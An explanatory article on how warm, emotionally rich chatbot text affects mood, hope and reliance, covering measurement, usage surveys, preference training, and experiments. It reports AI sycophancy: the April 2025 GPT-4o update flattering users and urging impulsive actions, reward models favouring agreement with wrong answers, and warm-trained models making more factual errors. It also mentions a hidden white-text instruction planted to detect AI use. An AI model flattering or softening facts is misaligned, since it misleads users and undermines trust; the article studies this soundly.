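# How emotionally rich AI-generated text affects mood, hope and reliance

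## What emotionally rich AI text is and how its effects are measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which developers train on huge collections of text to write fluent replies to almost anything. Much of what these chatbots write is emotionally rich, meaning that it expresses feeling or is meant to arouse it, for instance through empathy, enthusiasm, praise or a vivid story. People encounter such text when they ask a chatbot for comfort, but also when they ask for help with a CV. Psychologists and AI companies have begun to measure how it affects readers' mood and view of the future, and whether readers come to depend on it.

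Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has failed her accountancy exam for the second time and doubts that another try is worth it. It replies: "Oh, that hurts, especially after all those evenings of studying. And you're already thinking about the next attempt, which is amazing! Picture yourself in June, opening the email at the kitchen table, seeing the word 'pass' and ringing your sister." The remark about the evenings is empathy, because the chatbot names a feeling she probably has and gives a reason for it. "Amazing" is enthusiasm, with some praise. The email, the kitchen table and the phone call form a picture of the future vivid enough for her to imagine herself in it. A plainer reply might have given the date of the next sitting and the topics that candidates most often fail.

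The warm reply contains no information about her chance of passing. The lack of information alone does not make the reply manipulative, since manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. But if she leaves the chat feeling that she will pass, that feeling came from the reply's tone.

### The outcomes

She might "feel better" after that reply in several different ways, and researchers use a different question for each.

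Momentary mood is how a person feels right now. Psychologists usually split it into valence (how good or bad the feeling is) and arousal (how stirred up the person is). Anger and delight, for example, are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. A typical question is "How do you feel right now?", with one slider from very unpleasant to very pleasant and another from very calm to very stirred up. Excitement is a pleasant mood with high arousal. Researchers often measure it with the word "excited" from the list of mood words that David Watson, Lee Anna Clark and Auke Tellegen published in 1988. Respondents rate how well the word describes them, from 1 ("very slightly or not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

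The psychologist C. R. Snyder defined hope as a way of thinking about goals rather than a mood. In his account, it has two parts. Agency is the belief that one can get going and keep going, and pathways thinking is the belief that one can find routes to the goal. His scale measures agency with statements such as "I energetically pursue my goals" and pathways thinking with statements such as "I can think of many ways to get out of a jam." Respondents rate each statement from definitely false to definitely true. A candidate who is determined to pass but has no idea what to do differently has agency without pathways, and Snyder would not call her fully hopeful. His scale does not test whether hope is justified. Hope is false when it rests on a probability of success that the evidence does not support, so a researcher needs an independent estimate of the odds to detect it.

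Future self-continuity is how connected a person feels to their future self. Hal Hershfield and colleagues measured it with pairs of circles, one for the present self and one for the future self, that overlap to different degrees. Participants were asked roughly, "Which pair best shows how connected you feel to yourself in ten years?" A high score does not imply optimism, since someone can feel very close to a future self they expect to be miserable.

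Wellbeing means lasting emotional and social health. It changes slowly, and researchers track it over weeks with scales of depression, anxiety, loneliness and quality of life. On the four-item Patient Health Questionnaire, for example, respondents rate how often in the last two weeks they have been bothered by "feeling down, depressed, or hopeless", from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day).

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot regularly for comfort, encouragement or decisions about one's life. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026), a survey of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, measured something close to this by asking on how many days in a typical week people used AI tools "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns". People counted as heavy users if they did so every day, on five or six days for at least half an hour, or on three or four days for at least an hour.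 Heavy users made up 5.5% of the sample.

Overreliance is emotional reliance that displaces better sources of help or continues without benefit, so heavy use alone does not establish it. To look for displacement, Ueda asked people who had both used AI this way and seen a mental health professional whether their visits had changed since they started using it. Of these 511 people, 28.4% said they now went less often. Some may have replaced a therapist with a chatbot and been worse off for it, but others may have recovered or lost their insurance, and their answers don't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers have no agreed cut-off for overreliance and still argue over whether "addiction" is the right word for the worst cases.

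### Why the outcomes come apart

A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on the others. A soothing reply can improve an anxious person's mood by lowering arousal, while excitement stays the same or falls. The picture of the kitchen table in June may excite the exam candidate without giving her any more pathways, whereas a list of the topics she failed could give her a pathway but worsen her mood that evening. A person can also feel relief after every nightly chat for a month and be just as lonely at the end of it. The relief may even be what brings the person back, so that reliance grows as momentary mood improves.

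In *AI as your ally*, an experiment on venting to an AI, participants' anger, frustration and fear decreased, but their loneliness and sense of having social support did not change significantly. A non-significant result means that chance could explain the difference, not that there was no difference.

User ratings are a separate measure. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey of secondary school students in England. Of those who had used chatbots for mental health support and rated the experience, 55.9% called it helpful. A student could find a chatbot helpful and still want more support, and 63.2% of the chatbot users wanted more than they had received, from any source.

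Researchers without access to users sometimes analyze the text instead. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, used an automatic classifier to score the tone of users' messages from -1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). In coaching, counselling and similar chats, the tone became slightly more positive between each user's first three messages and last three. Anthropic cautions that this measures the language used in a single conversation, not users' emotional states or any lasting benefit. Part of the rise may also occur because people first describe a problem in bleak terms and then discuss it in more neutral words, which would raise the score even if nobody felt better.

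### The statistics

The standard way to address that kind of doubt is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to different conditions, for example half to a chatbot and half to something else (the control condition), and compare the groups afterwards. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything except what the researchers gave them. Without a control condition, a study of upset people will nearly always find improvement, since upset people tend to calm down anyway.

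What a chatbot trial measures depends on what its control group does. If the control group does nothing, the trial tests whether chatting is better than not chatting. If participants in the control group write in a diary, it tests whether the chatbot helps more than just putting a problem into words. Only a comparison between a warm chatbot and a neutral one that gives the same information isolates the effect of emotionally rich text.

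Many studies report mood on a scale from 0 to 100. A rise from 60 to 66 is 6 points, which some papers call percentage points because they treat the full scale as 100%, but it is a 10% increase, not a 6% one. Anthropic's tone scale spans only two units, so a shift of 0.1 covers the same share of the scale as 5 points out of 100.

Whether 6 points is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with. Cohen's d takes account of this by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

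d = (average of treatment group − average of control group) / standard deviation

If the chatbot group averages 66, the control group averages 60 and the standard deviation is 20, then d = 6/20 = 0.3. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped and we draw one person at random from each group, a d of 0.3 means the chatbot user will be in the better mood about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a standard deviation of 10, the same 6-point difference would give a d of 0.6.

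For yes-or-no outcomes, papers often give an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 40 of 100 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety use AI for support, and 28 of 100 people without symptoms do, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67, in the first group and 28/72, or 0.39, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71. But the share of users is only 1.43 times as high (40% against 28%), so people with symptoms are 43% more likely to use AI, not 71%. The two ratios are close when the behaviour is rare, and the gap between them grows as it becomes more common.

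Ueda found an odds ratio of 1.71 for people with moderate to severe symptoms, after adjusting for age, income, education and several other factors. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.36 to 2.15. For heavy use among people who had thought about suicide in the past year, the odds ratio was 2.42 (1.49 to 3.95). Ueda did not assign respondents to use chatbots, so distress may lead people to chatbots, chatbots may add to distress, or something the survey left out may cause both.

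### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, the preprint of a study in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, reports that 29.3% of 584 adults had used AI for mental health support, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Gawel's (2026) headline about the study, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, slightly overstates the overall figure. All 584 already used generative AI, so the figure does not describe adults in general. They also lived in Israel, and a single occasion was enough to count, according to Avi Blizovsky's report for the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026).

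Estimates from other surveys vary widely, for several reasons. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. It settled on about 27% but cautioned that no exact figure is possible yet.

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support depend partly on who answers the survey. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that one in ten did. Use falls steeply with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports rates of 20% among adults under 30, 13% among those aged 30 to 49, and 2% among those 65 and over. *Use of AI for emotional support* (2026), which covered 4,641 people in the US and six European countries, found rates ranging from 20% to 59% by country. Bodner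 and colleagues cite research suggesting that bots produce 30–50% of responses to some online surveys. In their review, the five polls that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, while the fourteen that did not or gave no procedure averaged 35.8%.

The time window a survey asks about makes as much difference. In a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), a third of people had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 19.2% of young respondents had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, but only about a sixth of these, or some 3% of the whole sample, did so at least weekly. The 35% weekly use in Ueda's survey looks high by comparison. Its respondents came from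 a commercial online panel, and the survey told them that "mental health concerns" included ordinary personal difficulties. Ueda warns against reading the result as a national estimate.

A survey's wording can also lower its estimate of chatbot use. The English school survey that Dolan describes listed chatbots among mental health supports ranging from websites to clinical services, and only 2.7% of 24,132 students reported using them in the past year. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may not think of that as mental health support. The survey also dates from early 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

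Company figures are lower still, because companies count conversations or messages, while surveys count people. Anthropic classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations in 2025 as affective, meaning that an emotional or psychological need motivated them. The newsletter Forklightning reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection. These figures are compatible with the surveys. If 100 people each have 50 conversations a month, and 30 of them seek comfort in five of theirs, then 30% of the people use the chatbot for emotional support, but they do so in only 150 of 5,000 conversations, or 3%.

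The company figures also depend on definitions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported about 6%, but it counted anyone who asked what they should do in their own life, and a quarter of those conversations were about careers. The study also filtered its sample of a million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. This keeps the heaviest users from dominating the result but misses everyone who asked for guidance on another day.

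## Why chatbots write warmly and encouragingly

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human text, including condolence letters, pep talks and online arguments. After this stage it can imitate many tones but has no tone of its own. If the exam candidate typed that she had failed again, the model might continue with a kind answer, a sneer or a post by another failed candidate, because all of these follow such messages online.

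Developers then train the model on example conversations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses "ideal responses written by humans or existing models" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). A model trained on examples that open with sympathy learns to do the same. Because earlier models write some of the examples, a new chatbot can also pick up the manner of an old one.

### How ratings shape the tone

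Next comes preference training, which adjusts the model so that it produces the replies people rate higher. In the usual method, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score, r. A standard formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, links the scores to the choices:

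P(reply A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose the warm reply to the exam candidate scores 3 and the plain one scores 2. The difference is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer the warm reply. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point difference gives 88%. Training the reward model works backwards from raters' choices to scores. If raters pick warm replies over plain ones in 73 of 100 comparisons, the model should learn to score the warm ones about a point higher. The scores don't show why raters preferred them. A rater may have found the warm reply clearer or simply enjoyed it.

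The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. This step can turn a slight liking into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the ideal result of such training with a simple rule:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

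Here β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that half of a chatbot's replies contain praise, and that raters prefer a reply with praise to an otherwise equal one in 55 of 100 comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, praise then adds about 0.2 points to a reply's score. Each unit of β, which we can picture as one batch of training updates, multiplies the odds of praise by 55/45, or 1.22. After one batch, 55% of replies contain praise. After five it is 73%, after ten 88% and after twenty 98%. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead to praise in nearly every reply, even though none of them asked for that.

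In real training, developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which limits β, and a good reward model may give unearned praise a lower score. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested how publicly available reward models score replies to a user who gives a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

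They also had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less where they favoured correction. So optimisation amplifies whatever bias the scores already have, rather than producing flattery by itself. The experiment concerned factual errors, and the argument that the same applies to praise and enthusiasm rests on the same mathematics, not on a direct test.

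Raters might favour agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as happens when a ChatGPT user presses the thumbs-up button. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a further source of bias, the rater's state at the time of rating.

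### What a rating cannot register

The score r depends on a message and a reply, which the rater usually judges within minutes. The exam candidate might give the kitchen-table reply a thumbs-up in March and fail again in June, but the rating would stay the same. Even if the company asked her in June how things had gone, it could hardly tell which of several hundred replies had helped or harmed her.

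The slow effects of a chatbot's replies can influence ratings only if raters foresee them. Someone who feels relief after every nightly chat but stays lonely may rate every reply highly. Asking more raters would not solve this, because they would all be judging before the slow effects appear.

### Character and tone settings

Companies also choose a character for their chatbots. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users, and that Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance. A developer can write the desired character into the training guidelines or train the model on conversations in that style. The quickest method is a system prompt, which gives the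 chatbot instructions before the user's first message.

Users can adjust the tone too. ChatGPT's custom instructions let them ask for blunt answers without compliments, for example. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised a choice of several default personalities, and the company has since published a help page on customising them. But the default still matters a great deal, because it reaches everyone who hasn't chosen something else, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring.

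### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That promise followed an update that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new version flattered people. OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

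OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up data can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs-up data contributed remains unknown.

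The update's results looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI released the update based on the positive evaluations and A/B test, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

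The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to please users would do well on these measures for the same reason it had done well in training.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". But a user who has come to rely on a chatbot too much may still be very satisfied with it.

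### Does warmth make models less accurate?

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show what a warmer tone does by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tried to isolate the effect of warmth. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4o itself. They compared each model with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

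The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. On plain questions, the warm versions made 7.43 percentage points more errors on average. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London", about the capital of France) and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a myth, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

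The researchers expected a result like this because people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, and models learn from what people write. They also checked other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but the gap in error rates was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

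An earlier version of the paper was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The published title is more cautious, stating only that warmth "can" reduce accuracy, which fits the evidence better. All five models date from 2024, and the authors note that companies may use more sophisticated training than the study did.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study lacked an obvious comparison with models trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They ran this comparison on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests Ibrahim and colleagues used.

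| Model | Replies used in training | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unchanged | -9 | -2 | -2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm | -9 | -6 | -3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unchanged | -9 | -5 | -3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Warm | -6 | -9 | -4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unchanged | -3 | -14 | -10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Warm | -2 | -5 | -9 |

Across the nine pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with unchanged replies and 5.9 with warm ones. This suggests that the training lowered accuracy regardless of tone. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long, rambling chats and short test questions.

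This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't refute it. Small models seem easier to damage, as the smallest Oxford model's general knowledge result also suggests, and the cold training that did little harm used much larger models. Nobody has yet reported the comparison with unchanged replies on those larger models.

Some of Shi and colleagues' other results also count against a uniformly warm tone. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without further training that could have damaged it, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Instructing it to be warm about feelings but direct about facts avoided this loss. The warm instruction halved a smaller model's accuracy in medical reasoning but raised its accuracy in mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt helped the model, Llama-3.1-8B, to work step by step.

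In another experiment, they trained the three small models on material closer to the test questions. On a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points when all the training replies were warm. When the tone suited the task (direct for mathematics, warm for emotional support), two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. Warmth itself therefore probably reduces performance, but the effect varies with the model and the task, and a chatbot that is warm only where warmth is useful may avoid much of it.

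### Warmth inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the link between warmth and agreement inside the models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and a concept such as happiness can correspond to a direction, a particular pattern of change in those numbers. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) ran stories about 171 emotions through two small models and extracted a direction for each emotion. The main difference among the directions matched human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, with correlations of up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other (1 would be a perfect match). The match for arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is) was weaker, at 0.45 or less, and depended on which model had written the stories.

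A model can represent happiness in this sense without feeling it. The correlations also don't show that the model uses these directions when it writes. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's numbers while it writes. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that steering with a "good news" direction pushed neutral prompts towards a positive tone.

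*The Geometry of Yes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports steering experiments on two larger models, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. The test prompts included bad business ideas, pseudoscience and delusional claims. Another AI model judged that about 20% of Qwen's unsteered replies and 17% of Gemma's validated the user's dubious premise. Steering towards "happy", "loving" and "proud" made the replies warmer and more sycophantic.

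The obvious explanation for the increase in sycophancy was that the positive emotions were mixed with approval-seeking. Steering towards approval-seeking and people-pleasing did raise sycophancy, to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. But after the experimenters subtracted what this direction shared with the positive emotions, steering along it no longer raised sycophancy. In Qwen, sycophancy was then about 18%, slightly below its starting level, and the replies stayed warm. A warm tone without extra agreement therefore seems possible, at least in these two models. It is still unclear why happiness and pride increase agreement. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated way to find such directions for traits including sycophancy. Developers could use it to notice changes in a model's character during training.

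### How the user's tone changes the replies

A chatbot's tone and content also depend on how the user writes. Users' sadness widened the accuracy gap in the Oxford study. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the accuracy of the original Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. But emotional remarks also made the models in this test slightly less likely to agree with users' opinions.

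In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) studied what happens when people direct their emotions at a chatbot. They had 200 Americans with supervisory jobs use GPT-4o to draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill. Participants then asked twice for a better draft, each using a randomly assigned approach: neutral, praise (telling ChatGPT to be proud of its work), anger, or blame (telling it to be ashamed).

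Four raters who didn't know the conditions scored how much the drafts improved, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.84 after neutral requests, 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger and 3.32 after blame. The blame score did not differ significantly from neutral. The difference between praise and neutral is about 0.7 standard deviations, fairly large by the usual rule of thumb. However, the researchers excluded 64 participants who hadn't followed the task instructions. People told to show emotion may also have asked for different changes to the draft, in which case tone would explain only part of the difference.

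In a second task, ChatGPT advised on whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might lead to 200 job losses. This part supports few conclusions, because the paper's summary and detailed results are inconsistent about which emotion changed the advice and how, and the overall differences fell just short of statistical significance.

Afterwards, participants had to write an email, without AI, to an imaginary employee who had forgotten a testing step before a product launch. To detect AI use, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and they excluded 19 emails that contained it. In the remaining 151, people who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion (2.21 against 1.38) and more hostility (2.08 against 1.21) than people who had praised it.

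Neither group differed significantly from the neutral one, so blaming a chatbot may have made people harsher, praising it may have made them kinder, or both. Participants also wrote to Jamie in the same session, just after being told to scold or praise the chatbot, so they may have carried on in the same tone. The study does not show whether people who are regularly rude to a chatbot are ruder to colleagues days later.

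## How a conversation changes mood within minutes

Many people feel better after telling a chatbot about a bad day, but writing about it in a diary might have helped them too. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 Americans who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot to 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics. After each chat or entry, participants rated how happy they felt at that moment from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy).

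The twelve shared topics ranged from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. For depression, participants had to describe a time they had felt very low. The journal writers covered all twelve topics in about a minute each, while the chatbot users discussed three randomly chosen topics for about five minutes each. The chatbot was GPT-4, with instructions in its system prompt to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to treat users as if they were confiding in a trusted therapist.

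The chatbot users were happier on average, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of the twelve topics. It was largest for unpleasant topics. Heffner and colleagues ranked the topics by how happy people were after journaling about them, then estimated how the gap between the groups changed along that ranking, adjusting for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression. They estimated a gap of about 18 points for hurt feelings, the lowest-ranked topic, and close to zero for gratitude, the highest-ranked. Eighteen points is a large gap, since people whose depression symptoms were one standard deviation worse were about 11 points less happy in the same analysis.

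### Were the two groups comparable?

Heffner and colleagues assigned the topics at random, but they don't report randomly assigning people to journaling or the chatbot. They recruited a separate sample for each. The journal writers averaged 37 years old and 62% were women, while the chatbot users averaged 45 and 43% were women. The journaling part seems to have come first, since the researchers reworded a clumsy question before they ran the chats.

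They also excluded 48 of the 382 chatbot users, compared with 7 of the 200 journal writers. Some of the 48 had given the same happiness rating every time, and others had not completed all three conversations. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to give up, the average for those who stayed would be too high.

The researchers compared the journal entries with the first messages to the chatbot, sent before it had written anything. The messages closely resembled the entries in length, tone and meaning. This makes it less likely that the chatbot users were simply more cheerful people, or that they wrote differently because they found the experiment exciting.

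However, these checks don't account for the difference in timing. Journal writers gave a rating about one minute after starting to recall a painful event, while chatbot users gave theirs after about five. Some of the 18 points may be recovery that would have happened anyway in the extra four minutes. A group that wrote in a journal for five minutes per topic would have shown how much.

The study also had no plain-spoken chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the warmth.

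### A formula for happiness after a chat

To explain the result, Heffner and colleagues applied an idea from research on decision-making to the words people write. In experiments where people win or lose money, their momentary happiness depends heavily on whether an outcome is better or worse than they expected. Researchers call the difference between the outcome and the expectation a prediction error.

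They had GPT-4 score the sentiment of each message, meaning how positive or negative its wording was, from 0 to 10. A sentiment prediction error is the sentiment of a user's message minus the sentiment "expected" at that point. For the first message, the expected sentiment is 5, the neutral midpoint. For every later message, it is the sentiment of the user's own first message. The model then adds up the errors:

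happiness = baseline + 2.20 × first error + 0.55 × middle error + 0.97 × last error

The middle error is the average across all messages between the first and the last. Its weight narrowly missed statistical significance, while the weights for the first and last errors were clearly above zero. The researchers describe the errors on the original 0–10 scale and don't mention standardising them, so a weight of 2.20 should mean that one extra point of sentiment in the first message goes with 2.20 extra points of happiness out of 100.

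Suppose the exam candidate writes three messages about failing, with sentiment scores of 2, 5 and 7. Her first error is 2 − 5 = −3, her middle error is 5 − 2 = 3, and her last error is 7 − 2 = 5. The model predicts:

2.20 × (−3) + 0.55 × 3 + 0.97 × 5 = −6.60 + 1.65 + 4.85 = −0.10

She would end up almost exactly at her baseline. If she had written a journal entry with a score of 2 instead, no later messages would offset it, and she would end up 6.60 points below her baseline. The predicted benefit of chatting over journaling is therefore 6.5 points.

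Heffner and colleagues fitted the weights using only the chats, then used them to predict each journal writer's average happiness. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.47, which is good for a model fitted without any journal entries. The model is much less accurate for a single conversation, with a typical error of about 23 points, compared with 24 for a simpler version that weighted all messages equally.

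It is also doubtful that expectations have much to do with it. Nobody asked the participants what they expected, and the expected values in the model are just the number 5 and the sentiment of the first message. If we multiply out the formula, they disappear:

happiness = baseline − 11 + 0.68 × first sentiment + 0.55 × middle sentiment + 0.97 × last sentiment

This again gives −0.10 for the exam candidate, and it matches the original for any other conversation of at least three messages. So the data fit the theory about expectations, but they fit equally well the simpler idea that people who write cheerfully, especially at the end of a chat, feel cheerful. The cheerful words may also reflect a better mood rather than cause it.

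### How users drift towards the chatbot's tone

The formula doesn't explain why someone's messages would become more positive during a chat about failure, so Heffner and colleagues examined the chatbot's replies. Across whole conversations, the chatbot's sentiment was roughly 3.90 + 0.59 × the user's sentiment. That would be about 5.1 with a gloomy user at 2 and about 8.6 with a cheerful user at 8. The chatbot followed the user's tone but was nearly always more positive. The gap is about three points for the gloomy user and less than one for the cheerful user, which may be why chatting helped most with unpleasant topics.

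Users' sentiment then moved towards the chatbot's. On negative topics, users' sentiment rose by 0.94 points with each exchange, and the chatbot's rose by 0.82. When a chatbot message was one point more positive, the user's next message tended to be 0.35 points more positive, even after the researchers allowed for the tone of the user's previous message. Users influenced the chatbot's tone just as strongly. On negative topics, the chatbot's last message explained more of the user's tone than the user's own last message did (69% of the variation that the two explained together, compared with 46% on positive topics).

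On happy topics, users' sentiment fell slightly, by 0.37 points per exchange, while the chatbot's stayed about the same. Someone who starts by describing a perfect day has little room to become more positive, and follow-up questions often lead to more ordinary matters. The reverse could happen on sad topics, and may have happened in Anthropic's analysis of Claude chats. People start with the low point, so part of the rise in sentiment might occur with any conversation partner, even a fairly neutral one.

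Heffner and colleagues also worry that a chatbot that keeps steering people towards positive content may distract them from working through a problem. The exam candidate could feel happier after five minutes discussing her strengths than after five minutes discussing why she failed the tax paper, although the second conversation might help more with her next attempt. The study measured nothing after the session, and mood gains like these may fade over a month of regular use.

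### Feeling heard after online abuse

A short exchange can also make people feel heard, which psychologists define as sensing that someone has recognised and respected their views and feelings. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) studied this feeling in relation to verbal harassment, which often aims to silence people. They chose six abusive comments from social media, ranging from "You are a loser" to "You deserve to die", and collected 3,652 supportive replies from 604 laypeople, 216 mental health professionals and four language models.

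The models' replies suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping, compared with 1.3 in the human replies. Laypeople mostly recommended avoiding the problem, such as by ignoring or blocking the harasser. Models more often recommended doing something about it, such as reporting the comment or asking friends for support. GPT-4o also rated the models' replies as far more empathetic, but it had written some of them itself.

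In the second part of the research, Bergner and colleagues asked 431 people to imagine that a stranger had sent them one of the comments and that they had asked for support. Each participant then read three replies in random order, one each by GPT-4o, a professional and a layperson, and rated them on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | GPT-4o | Professionals | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
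| Feeling able to cope | 5.45 | 3.83 | 3.96 |

GPT-4o's replies were rated higher than the professionals' on feeling heard (d = 0.82) and coping (d = 1.15). Both effects are large. In random pairings, GPT-4o would get the higher rating about 72% of the time on feeling heard and 79% on coping.

The larger effect, on coping, may have little to do with warmth. One statement participants rated was "This response helps me to make a plan of action and follow it." A reply with five suggestions should do well on that statement even if its tone is cold. Bergner and colleagues found that reply length didn't explain the results, but they don't report adjusting for the number of suggestions. The models may have helped mainly by offering ways to reach a goal, which Snyder's theory of hope calls pathways.

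The researchers also found that readers who felt more heard by a reply felt more able to cope, and they suggest that feeling heard leads to feeling able to cope. But readers gave both ratings right after reading the same reply, so the link may have another explanation. Someone who found the reply useful for making a plan might feel heard for that reason, or might rate a good reply highly on everything.

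Nobody in the experiment was being harassed at the time. More than half of the participants (239) had experienced online harassment before, and their ratings were similar to everyone else's, but remembering abuse is different from having just received it. Participants rated how each reply affected them but did not report their mood before and after. They also saw three replies in a row, which probably made the differences between the replies more noticeable.

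The professionals were at a disadvantage too. Therapists normally begin by asking questions, but here they had to write a single message to a stranger they knew almost nothing about. The experiment shows that GPT-4o writes better one-off messages of support than these professionals did, but not that half an hour with GPT-4o is better than half an hour with a therapist, or that anyone coped better the next day.

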